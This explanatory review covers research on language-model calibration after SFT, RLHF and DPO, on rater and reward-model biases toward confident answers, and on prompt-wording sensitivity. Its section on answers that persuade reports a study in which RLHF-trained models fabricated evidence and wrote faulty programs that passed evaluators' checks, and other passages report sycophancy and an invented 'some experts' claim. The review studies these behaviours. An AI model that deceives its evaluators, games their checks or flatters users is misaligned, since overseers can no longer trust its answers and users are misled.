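OpenAI trained ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, so experiments on example answers cover only part of its training. To find out what RLHF does, researchers have measured how confident models are and how often they are right before and after RLHF.

### How researchers measure calibration

They give the model many questions, record its confidence in each answer, and sort the answers into groups, called bins, with similar confidence. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number:

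ECE = Σ (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 75% of the first group and 60% of the second group right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 33 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, the model would have been overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, with an ECE of 0.18. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the two errors would cancel out and the ECE would be 0.

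A low ECE also doesn't mean the confidence is informative. The model in the first example is right 69% of the time. If it reported a confidence of 0.69 for every answer, its ECE would be 0, but nobody could use that number to decide which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore often report AUROC and the Brier score as well. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25.

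### GPT-4's two plots

OpenAI published the best-known comparison in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It tested the base model and the finished model on the same subset of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. These probabilities closely matched accuracy in the base model but not in the finished one, and OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the change, because the two versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice parts of the professional and academic exams that OpenAI tried.

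The test used only questions where the right answer was one of four options in the prompt, and the model couldn't decline to answer. A user who asks for someone's birthday provides no options, and the model can word the same answer in many ways. OpenAI also compared the model only before and after post-training, so the plots don't show the separate effects of SFT and RLHF.

A model can be worse calibrated than its own base model and still be much better calibrated than an older chatbot. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a test of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the series behind the first ChatGPT, on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time.

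### What base models can predict about their own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested base models from the AI company Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and putting 20 example questions in the prompt didn't help. This bias was present before any fine-tuning. Choosing "none of the above" is different from saying "I don't know", but both require the model to pass over specific answers.

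The researchers also had the models answer open questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities the models assigned to "true" were poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 50%. With 20 examples, the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. On short-answer tasks, the judgments improved further when the prompt showed five of the model's own answers to the same question.

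The model needed further training to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. For each question, Kadavath and colleagues collected 30 answers from the model and counted the correct ones. They then added an output to the model and trained the model to estimate its chance of answering correctly. The table gives the AUROC of these estimates for the largest model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and code |
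|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model trained only on trivia could partly predict its success on other tasks, although its estimates there were often badly calibrated. It might have learned only which questions are hard for any model. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's, so the estimates contained some information about the particular model.

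### Correcting an RLHF model with temperature

Kadavath and colleagues also tried a quick experiment on models that had gone through RLHF. Their calibration looked very poor, but a single adjustment largely repaired it on three different evaluations. The adjustment was to the temperature, *T*, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more even when it is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1. Each probability *p* is raised to the power 1/*T*, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1:

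adjusted *p* = *p*^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*^(1/*T*)

Suppose a model gives four options the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. At the temperature of 2.5 that the researchers used, each probability is raised to the power 1/2.5, or 0.4. The first becomes 0.988 and the others 0.158 each. Dividing each by their sum, 1.463, gives the first option a probability of about 0.68 and the others about 0.11 each.

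Changing the temperature keeps the options in the same order, so the model's top answer and accuracy stay the same. Because one temperature worked on three evaluations, RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's preferences in a fairly regular way. If the base model's probabilities were accurate, RLHF roughly raised them to the power 2.5. A 2-to-1 preference between two answers would become nearly 6 to 1, increasing the preferred answer's probability from 67% to 85%.

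Kadavath and colleagues considered this unsurprising, because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's output on whatever earns the most reward. They warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature cannot undo.

### Which stage does the damage?

In 2023, researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B and found the same loss of calibration that OpenAI had found in GPT-4. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the training stages separately in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* and came to a different conclusion about RLHF. They first measured the ECE of LLaMA 7B, an earlier base model from Meta, on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

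Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and in almost every setup the harm grew as training continued. The Alpaca examples, written by an OpenAI model, worsened calibration more than conversations written by volunteers did, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the examples being too alike. When they applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to the Alpaca-tuned model, calibration did not get significantly worse, even after three passes through the data.

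Their version of RLHF may have been too mild to harm calibration much. GPT-4, instead of people, ranked the answers used to train the reward model. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their SFT tests, LoRA had already kept the loss of calibration small.

Other evidence supports the finding that supervised fine-tuning alone can make a model overconfident. On MMLU, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA had an accuracy of 57.8% and an average confidence of 58.0%. Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, had an accuracy of 58.6% but an average confidence of 76.3%.

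### Calibration over meanings

Most of these tests measured the probability of a single token, such as the letter B. In an open answer, the model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of one wording understates its confidence in the city. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, dealt with this by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group's answer was right. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 70%.

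More than 650 tests covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and used trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size and whether they replied with a word or a sentence. Many of the chat-tuned versions were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration much as Kalai and colleagues explained why pretraining pushes the δ of the singleton bound towards zero. Suppose that, for each question in a set, a model puts 70% of its probability on answers with one meaning, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Lowering the model's confidence would reduce the loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement.

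To make this change, however, the model has to lower the probability of every wording of the favoured answer, starting with the first token, so before it begins writing it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to give that answer. The researchers tested this by training small LoRA additions to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Among the Qwen 2.5 base models they tried, those whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left, but they partly conjectured that pretraining makes these improvements.

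The explanation also predicts that calibration should fail when a model reasons its way to an answer that it could not have predicted at the start. Base models did become underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on maths problems. If 60% of a model's solutions end in the right number and the rest end in various wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. If this happens on nearly every question, the accuracy of the most common answers is close to 100%, well above the model's confidence.

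For one family of models, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the stages of fine-tuning by testing the base Mistral 7B, a version with SFT, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports significant overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B after DPO, and describes a further round of fine-tuning that reduced it.

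| Model | Training compared | What the confidence refers to | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Base model and finished model | Letters of multiple-choice answers | Much worse in the finished model |
| Anthropic's models | Base models and RLHF versions | Answers on three evaluations | Very poor after RLHF, largely repaired by temperature |
| LLaMA 7B | Before and after SFT | Next tokens, names and multiple-choice letters | Generally worse after SFT |
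| LLaMA 7B | SFT, then RLHF with LoRA | Next tokens, names and multiple-choice letters | No significant further loss |
| Mistral 7B | SFT, then DPO | Meanings of sampled answers | Much worse after DPO |

These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's plots would look the same whether SFT or RLHF had harmed calibration, so they don't contradict Zhu's finding. Zhu and Nakkiran disagree more directly about SFT. SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which tends to produce good calibration on new text that resembles the training data. But Zhu and colleagues trained repeatedly on a small set of examples and tested the model on other kinds of text, where that calibration may not hold. The results on preference training may differ because of the method and its strength, since Zhu's version changed only a few added parameters. None of these experiments varied the model, method and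 measure one at a time, so these explanations are tentative.

Measured confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that chat-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

### Asking the model how sure it is

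The 2023 evaluation that included Llama 2 70B also tested the verbalized confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on three sets of questions. Verbalized confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often halving the expected calibration error (ECE). Users could therefore still recover some of the information lost from the probabilities by asking the models how confident they were.

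The forum post *are language models good at making predictions* tested the probabilities GPT-4 gave for future events. Events it rated at 20% happened about 35% to 40% of the time, and events it rated at 80% happened only about 60% to 75% of the time.

Newer models can be less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports how closely the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano matched their accuracy when they labelled texts for researchers. On two of the tasks, rating humour and one dimension of emotion, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.27 to 0.62. Adjusting the temperature removed between about a quarter and three fifths of this error. A higher temperature can only move a single stated probability towards 50%, so it cannot correct a model that is 80% confident but right 15% of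 the time.

Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, reduced the ECE to about 0.03 or less on both tasks. But on the humour task the Brier score was still about 0.23, close to the 0.25 a program would get by always reporting 50%. The adjusted confidence scores matched accuracy on average but did little to separate correct labels from incorrect ones.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

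Reinforcement learning can make models overconfident even without human raters. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in maths and coding. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on a difficult maths competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98.

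The measure of overconfidence was a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This version was preferred because ordinary ECE can fall when a model gets better at the task, even if its confidence stays the same. For example, a model that always reports 98% confidence has an ECE of 0.68 when it is right 30% of the time and 0.48 when it is right half the time.

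The reward explains much of the effect. If a correct solution earns 1 point and an incorrect one earns 0, the model gets the most reward on a practice problem by always writing the same correct solution. A probability of nearly 100% is justified for that solution, but the model may give an equally high probability to a wrong solution on a similar new problem. In RLHF, reward models that favour confident answers could add to this overconfidence, but the reward in this experiment came only from checking the answers.

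Ma and colleagues tried two existing methods that add calibration to the reward. Both reduced overconfidence but also made the model less accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning did. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because changes that make correct solutions more probable also tend to raise its confidence, which is already too high.

Their own method has the model write its solution first and then state its confidence. Training rewards the solution for being correct and the stated confidence for matching the results, including the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same problem. Each reward affects only its own part of the text. Across five maths benchmarks, the method reduced the ECE from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128 and kept the accuracy gains of ordinary reinforcement learning.

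These experiments concern maths, and developers publish little that would show whether their latest chatbots have the same problem with facts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Why better probabilities would not stop confabulation

A distorted probability matters most when software uses it to decide whether to answer. For example, software might show a chatbot's answer only if the chatbot gives it a probability above 75%. If the chatbot gives 97% to answers that are right only 68% of the time, the software will show answers it should have withheld. Setting the temperature to 2.5 before checking the probability would fix this.

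ChatGPT's users had no such filter. They saw an admission of ignorance only if the model wrote one, which depended on how probable "I don't know" was compared with other replies. Correcting the probabilities after the model has written its reply does not change the text. Generating the reply at the higher temperature could make the answers worse, because in the four-option example the model would pick one of its less probable answers 32% of the time instead of 3%.

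Good calibration doesn't make a model abstain when it is uncertain. For example, a model that doesn't know a person's birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability and still answer with a date. A reader could see the uncertainty by sampling 50 answers, but not by reading one.

Post-training made GPT-4's multiple-choice probabilities less reliable but greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA. This is some evidence that a model's calibration can worsen without its answers becoming less truthful, so the loss of calibration is only weak evidence that RLHF made chatbots invent more answers. The probabilities became less useful as a warning of wrong answers, but most users never saw them. RLHF may also have discouraged models from writing "I don't know", depending on how the raters and reward models scored that reply.

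## Studies of raters and reward models: is confident error rewarded?

A common explanation for chatbots' bluffing is that human feedback causes it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives a strong version of this explanation, in which raters penalize replies that refuse to answer or admit uncertainty, reward models learn to do the same, and RLHF then trains the chatbot to produce whatever looks like knowledge. Researchers have tested this by comparing models before and after RLHF, counting which answers raters chose, and giving reward models the same answer with more and less confidence attached.

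### Made-up content in GPT-3, the SFT model and InstructGPT

OpenAI made the first such comparison for InstructGPT, but accounts of the result disagree. *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works* (2023) cites the InstructGPT paper for the claim that RLHF often worsens hallucination. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says they make up facts less often than GPT-3. The figures OpenAI gave with the announcement, averaged over three model sizes, are compatible with both claims.

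| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT (after RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with made-up content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

InstructGPT made things up less than half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the model trained only to imitate example answers (SFT). These comparisons use a rate of 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues gives 21%, which doesn't change the order. On TruthfulQA, the SFT model scored almost the same as GPT-3, and InstructGPT scored nearly twice as high as either.

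The rise from 7.8% to 17.2% does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the SFT model in the table was not InstructGPT's starting point. Ouyang and colleagues trained that SFT model for 16 passes over the example answers. They started reinforcement learning from a model trained for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in, and they kept mixing in pretraining text during RLHF. InstructGPT may therefore have kept more of GPT-3's behavior for reasons unrelated to the raters.

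Reply length could also explain part of the gap. Raters marked whether each reply contained any made-up content, so a longer reply had more chances to fail. If every sentence had a 4% chance of adding something invented, raters would mark about 8% of two-sentence replies and 18% of five-sentence ones. The published figures do not adjust for length.

More importantly, replies were supposed to draw only on the supplied text, so the test did not measure recall. A true detail added from memory would count as made up, and a model that knew nothing about the subject could pass by copying. The result is good evidence that InstructGPT stuck to its source less closely than the SFT model did, but it is little evidence about which of them would invent a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, when answering from memory.

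TruthfulQA tests what a model says without a source, although its questions target popular misconceptions instead of rare facts. The appendix to the InstructGPT paper reports results for each stage of training, and the next table gives those for the largest models as percentages of answers. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. In the second half of the table, the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

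| Model | Instruction | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 25.1 | 3.3 | 71.6 |
| SFT model | None | 27.1 | 24.4 | 48.5 |
| InstructGPT | None | 68.9 | 2.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-3 | Abstain if unsure | 22.6 | 34.4 | 43.0 |
| SFT model | Abstain if unsure | 25.7 | 40.8 | 33.5 |
| InstructGPT | Abstain if unsure | 49.4 | 32.1 | 18.5 |

Without the instruction, the SFT model gave true but uninformative answers to about a quarter of the questions, while InstructGPT almost never did. This would be expected if raters disliked evasive replies. But InstructGPT also gave fewer false answers, so it was not simply replacing evasive answers with made-up ones. It could still decline to answer when the prompt asked it to.

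These scores came from an automatic judge. Two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out that it overstated the gains from RLHF, according to the paper's acknowledgments. When people graded the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### What OpenAI asked its raters to reward

OpenAI prioritised helpfulness during training, which could favour a full answer over one that admitted a gap. But it also told its raters to reward "epistemic humility". Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result. They suspected that the humility instruction was partly responsible, because it had led the reward model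 to score hedging highly. If they were right, OpenAI's raters rewarded hedging on at least some prompts, the opposite of what *The Polite Liar* describes.

A cautiously worded answer can still contain confabulation, though. The researchers also asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer, then described several theories, including one it attributed to "some experts", that eating a sock brings the brain out of its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. A rater looking for humility would find it in that reply, even though the experts were invented.

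Raters can also have good reasons to mark a hedge down. The instructions for OpenAI's final evaluation gave the example of a user asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The reply "it's not totally clear" would be misleading, because she never went to jail, and raters were told to favour a reply that rejected the premise. Researchers who find that raters prefer unhedged answers therefore need to check whether the hedges were warranted.

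### How raters treat expressions of doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a preference in four public datasets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Two came from OpenAI's WebGPT and summarization projects, one came from Anthropic, and one was synthetic. The researchers searched all the answers for phrases of doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") and certainty ("I'm 100% certain").

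Zhou and colleagues found phrases of doubt in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. They had expected phrases of certainty to be more common in preferred answers, but these were also slightly more common in rejected ones, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatically certain ones. The researchers concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

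The effect is small, and it could arise even if raters had no objection to hedging, because models tend to hedge when they are more likely to be wrong. In the same study, nine chatbots' answers were right 32% of the time when they included phrases of doubt, compared with 53% when they included phrases of certainty. Raters who preferred correct answers would therefore reject hedged ones more often. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the answer the same and change only the wording.

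Zhou and colleagues showed 25 ordinary readers the openings of replies to difficult questions about capital cities. Each opening, such as "I think it's...", stopped before the answer, and the readers chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10%. They relied on plain openings, which expressed neither confidence nor doubt, about as often as on confident ones.

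If raters read answers in the same way, a chatbot only has to leave out expressions of doubt and gains nothing by claiming to be certain. That fits the datasets, where raters slightly preferred plain answers to emphatic ones. It also fits the nine chatbots' answers to a plain multiple-choice prompt in 2023, only about 5% of which contained any phrase of confidence or doubt.

The readers were also slow to recover from confident errors. In a longer game, a fictional assistant gave five confidently wrong answers during the first 20 of 50 rounds. Its wording matched its accuracy in the other rounds, but readers made the right decision in those rounds only 86% of the time. When the five misleading replies were instead correct but needlessly hedged, that figure was 98%.

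### Reward models can exaggerate a weak preference

Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the four datasets they had searched. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, phrases of certainty 0.82 and phrases of doubt −1.86.

Under the formula OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged wording would mean that raters choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. The raters' actual preference was far weaker. Some of the difference probably comes from the test, which again used openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them, while the reward model had been trained on complete answers. Still, a reward model has to extrapolate when it scores text unlike its training data, and its scores can imply much stronger preferences than the raters showed.

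Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used complete answers. They took pairs from RewardBench, a dataset for testing reward models in which one answer is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end. A high score was a random whole number from 7 to 10, and a low score was one from 0 to 3. A prompt explained the scale to the reward model. The researchers then made four comparisons:

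| Answers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Better and worse answer, with no confidence scores | The better answer usually scores higher |
| Better answer with low confidence, worse answer with high confidence | The worse answer wins much more often than before |
| The better answer, with high and with low confidence | High confidence scores higher |
| The worse answer, with high and with low confidence | High confidence scores higher |

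The last comparison is the most informative, because high confidence is appropriate for a good answer, but a reward model should not score a bad answer higher for expressing it. Leng and colleagues found the bias toward high confidence in a conventional reward model and in a model trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores.

They also asked two open chat models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions, using versions from before and after preference training. The earlier versions used a wide range of scores, while the later ones mostly chose scores near the top. A biased reward would produce this pattern, but the comparison does not prove that the bias caused it.

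The experiment also does not show that raters taught the reward models to favour confidence. Leng and colleagues point out that the usual preference data contain hardly any answers with explicit confidence scores, so raters had little chance to judge them. The reward models may have extended a preference for assured prose to numbers, or they may have learned to associate high numbers with good answers during pretraining. In either case, RLHF could reward overconfidence that raters had not asked for.

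### Answers that please and answers that persuade

Raters may also choose a false answer because they like it or because it convinces them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the first possibility with about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data. They had GPT-4 note how the two answers in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness or agreement with the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these differences. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors, although no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal.

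The researchers also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on replies to users who had stated a misconception. It gave a higher score to a well-written reply that agreed with the user than to a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower about 45% of the time. The language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human feedback was not the only cause.

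Sycophancy explains why a chatbot would endorse a user's mistake, but not why it would invent a birthday when the user has offered no date to agree with. The persuasiveness of the answer matters more there. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues examined persuasiveness by giving people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers was correct. The model answered questions about long passages in one task and wrote programs in the other.

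RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about passages and 18 on programming tasks. The models had learned to pick out or fabricate evidence for wrong answers about the passages, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple checks.

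This is the best evidence for the December 2022 commenter's argument that mistaken raters reward deception. But the researchers chose tasks that are hard to check in a few minutes. A rater can look up a well-known person's birthday in seconds but may never find an obscure person's, so the problem should be worst for the facts the model is also most likely to lack.

### Changing what the reward measures

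If models confabulate because of what the reward measures, a better reward should reduce confabulation even when training still uses reinforcement learning or preference data. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) replaced the human rater with an automatic check. They sampled several replies to a prompt, estimated how many of the claims in each were true, and trained the model with DPO to prefer the more accurate replies. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model had a 58% lower rate of factual errors in biographies and a 40% lower rate in answers to medical questions than Llama 2 Chat of the same size, which Meta had trained on human preferences. The reward in *TruthRL* also reduced invented answers.

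Leng and colleagues kept the ordinary reward model and corrected its bias. In their first method, they trained it further to score good answers higher when the stated confidence was high and bad answers higher when the stated confidence was low. On a set of school maths problems, a Llama 3 model trained with the corrected reward had an expected calibration error 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than one trained with the ordinary reward.

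Their second method changes the calculation instead. Let *r* be the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence statement, *a* the running average of recent scores, and *s* the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The new reward is:

reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *a*)(*s* − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9, but only 1.4 with a confidence of 0.2. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with the higher confidence and 0.6 with the lower one.

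Both methods avoid the expense of fact-checking by using the reward model's score in place of correctness. If the reward model scores a false answer highly, the model being trained earns extra for stating high confidence in it. The formula also gives a model that is 60% sure no reason to report its confidence honestly. Because the reward changes linearly with *s*, the model earns the most by stating 100% if its answer is likely to score above average and 0% if it is likely to score below.

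A proper scoring rule, as the commenter proposed in 2022, does give the model such a reason. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used one for questions with known answers. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it reports 60%, but only 0.2 if it claims to be certain. In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model reports *p*, and that reward is *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, training on this reward also favors finding the answer most likely to be right.

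Some scoring rules would remove that second incentive. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0.

Damani and colleagues reported that their reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, even on kinds of questions absent from training. But in 2026, Ma and colleagues had to reward the solution and the stated confidence separately to avoid losing accuracy. The effect of calibration training on accuracy therefore seems to depend on how the training is done.

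All these rewards for calibrated confidence require someone to know the right answer to each practice question, which is easy in maths and trivia but hard for the open-ended requests that made up most of InstructGPT's data. A model trained this way may still write an invented date, with a low confidence score beside it. Readers in Zhou's study ignored about 90% of hedged replies, which suggests that the low score would be a useful warning.

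### The missing link to ChatGPT

OpenAI has not released the comparisons it used to train InstructGPT or ChatGPT, so nobody outside the company can count how often its raters preferred a confident error to an admission of ignorance. The two OpenAI datasets in Zhou's study are the closest public substitute, but they came from earlier projects and cover summaries and answers based on web searches, where the rater had a source to check.

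The details OpenAI published about InstructGPT's data give mixed hints about whether confident errors were rewarded. Only 12.4% of the prompts used for the reward model were questions to answer from general knowledge, while 45.6% asked the model to generate text such as stories or advertisements. Customers want invention in creative writing, and a reward model could have carried some tolerance for it over to factual questions. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge, which should have kept out some mistaken judgments but also left the reward model to extrapolate on difficult subjects. To save money, they had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data would rarely show where raters disagreed.

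The public experiments also don't compare invented answers with "I don't know", the two options a chatbot has when it lacks a fact. That comparison matters most for confabulation. Zhou and colleagues studied answers with hedges, and Leng and colleagues studied answers with numerical confidence scores. Researchers could test this directly by asking raters to choose between an invented answer and "I don't know" for facts they cannot easily check. They would train one reward model on those choices and another on choices made by raters who could see the right answer, then compare how often chatbots trained with each reward model say "I don't know".

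## Prompt experiments: how much does wording change the answer?

In OpenAI's 2022 example of prompt sensitivity, ChatGPT replied that it did not know the answer to a question, then answered it when the user rephrased it slightly. Researchers measure how common such changes are with perturbation experiments. They take questions with known answers, change the format, wording or order of the prompt without changing the right answer, and compare the responses.

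### Separating wording from chance

Random sampling alone can change a chatbot's answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6. If an experimenter runs the same prompt twice, one answer will be right and the other wrong 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If the experimenter rewords the question between runs and the new wording has no effect, this will still happen 48% of the time.

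The rate of disagreement can fall even when the wording matters. Suppose the old wording gets a right answer with probability 0.6 and the new wording with probability 0.8. Two runs of the old wording differ in correctness 48% of the time, while one run of each wording differs 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44% of the time. To isolate the effect of wording, the experimenter also has to run each prompt repeatedly. Two runs of the new wording differ 32% of the time, so the average for two runs of the same wording is 40%. The remaining 4 percentage points are the effect of wording, which always equals the square of the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.2².

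Greedy decoding removes the randomness but can exaggerate small effects. If a model is choosing between two answers and a new wording lowers the probability of the right one from 51% to 49%, its answer under greedy decoding switches from always right to always wrong. A user of an ordinary chatbot, which samples its answers, would hardly notice the difference.

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, compared greedy decoding with random sampling in models that included two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They gave each model several altered versions of a text to classify and measured the share of its answers that differed from the most common one. This share was lower with greedy decoding, so chance explains some of the variation in sampled answers. However, altering the text can change the right answer, so some of the remaining variation may be justified.

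Average accuracy is also a poor guide to stability. If a model scores 70% on the same 100 questions with each of two prompts, it may miss the same 30 questions both times or two completely different sets of 30. In the second case, changing the prompt changes whether the model is correct on 60 questions, but the score stays the same. The difference in accuracy between two prompts is therefore only the minimum share of questions on which correctness changed.

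### Changing only the format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering of prompts without changing the words. Each was a "few-shot" prompt, containing an instruction, one or five solved examples, and a new item to classify. The researchers kept the examples and their order the same throughout.

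A small grammar defines the possible formats. A field consists of a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other characters or line breaks join the fields. The grammar can replace the separators, capitalize the labels, or change list markers from "(A)" to "[I]". When it changes the list markers, it also updates any mention of them in the instruction. It excludes unnatural combinations, such as a line break inside a field but none between fields.

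Sclar and colleagues tested 19 multiple-choice tasks and 34 other classification tasks. For each task, they picked ten formats at random and calculated the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. In most tests, they counted the model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than any other valid option.

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but several tasks had spreads of more than 70, and the spread for Llama 2 13B reached 76. The researchers also tested single changes to a format. In one task, a model had to decide which of four kinds of stereotype or anti-stereotype a passage contained. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

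Chance accounts for some of the smaller spreads. If ten formats each had a true accuracy of 50% and each were tested on a separate set of 1,000 items, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 5 points on average. The researchers used the same items for every format, which should reduce this difference. But ten formats are a small sample, and adding more can only increase the spread.

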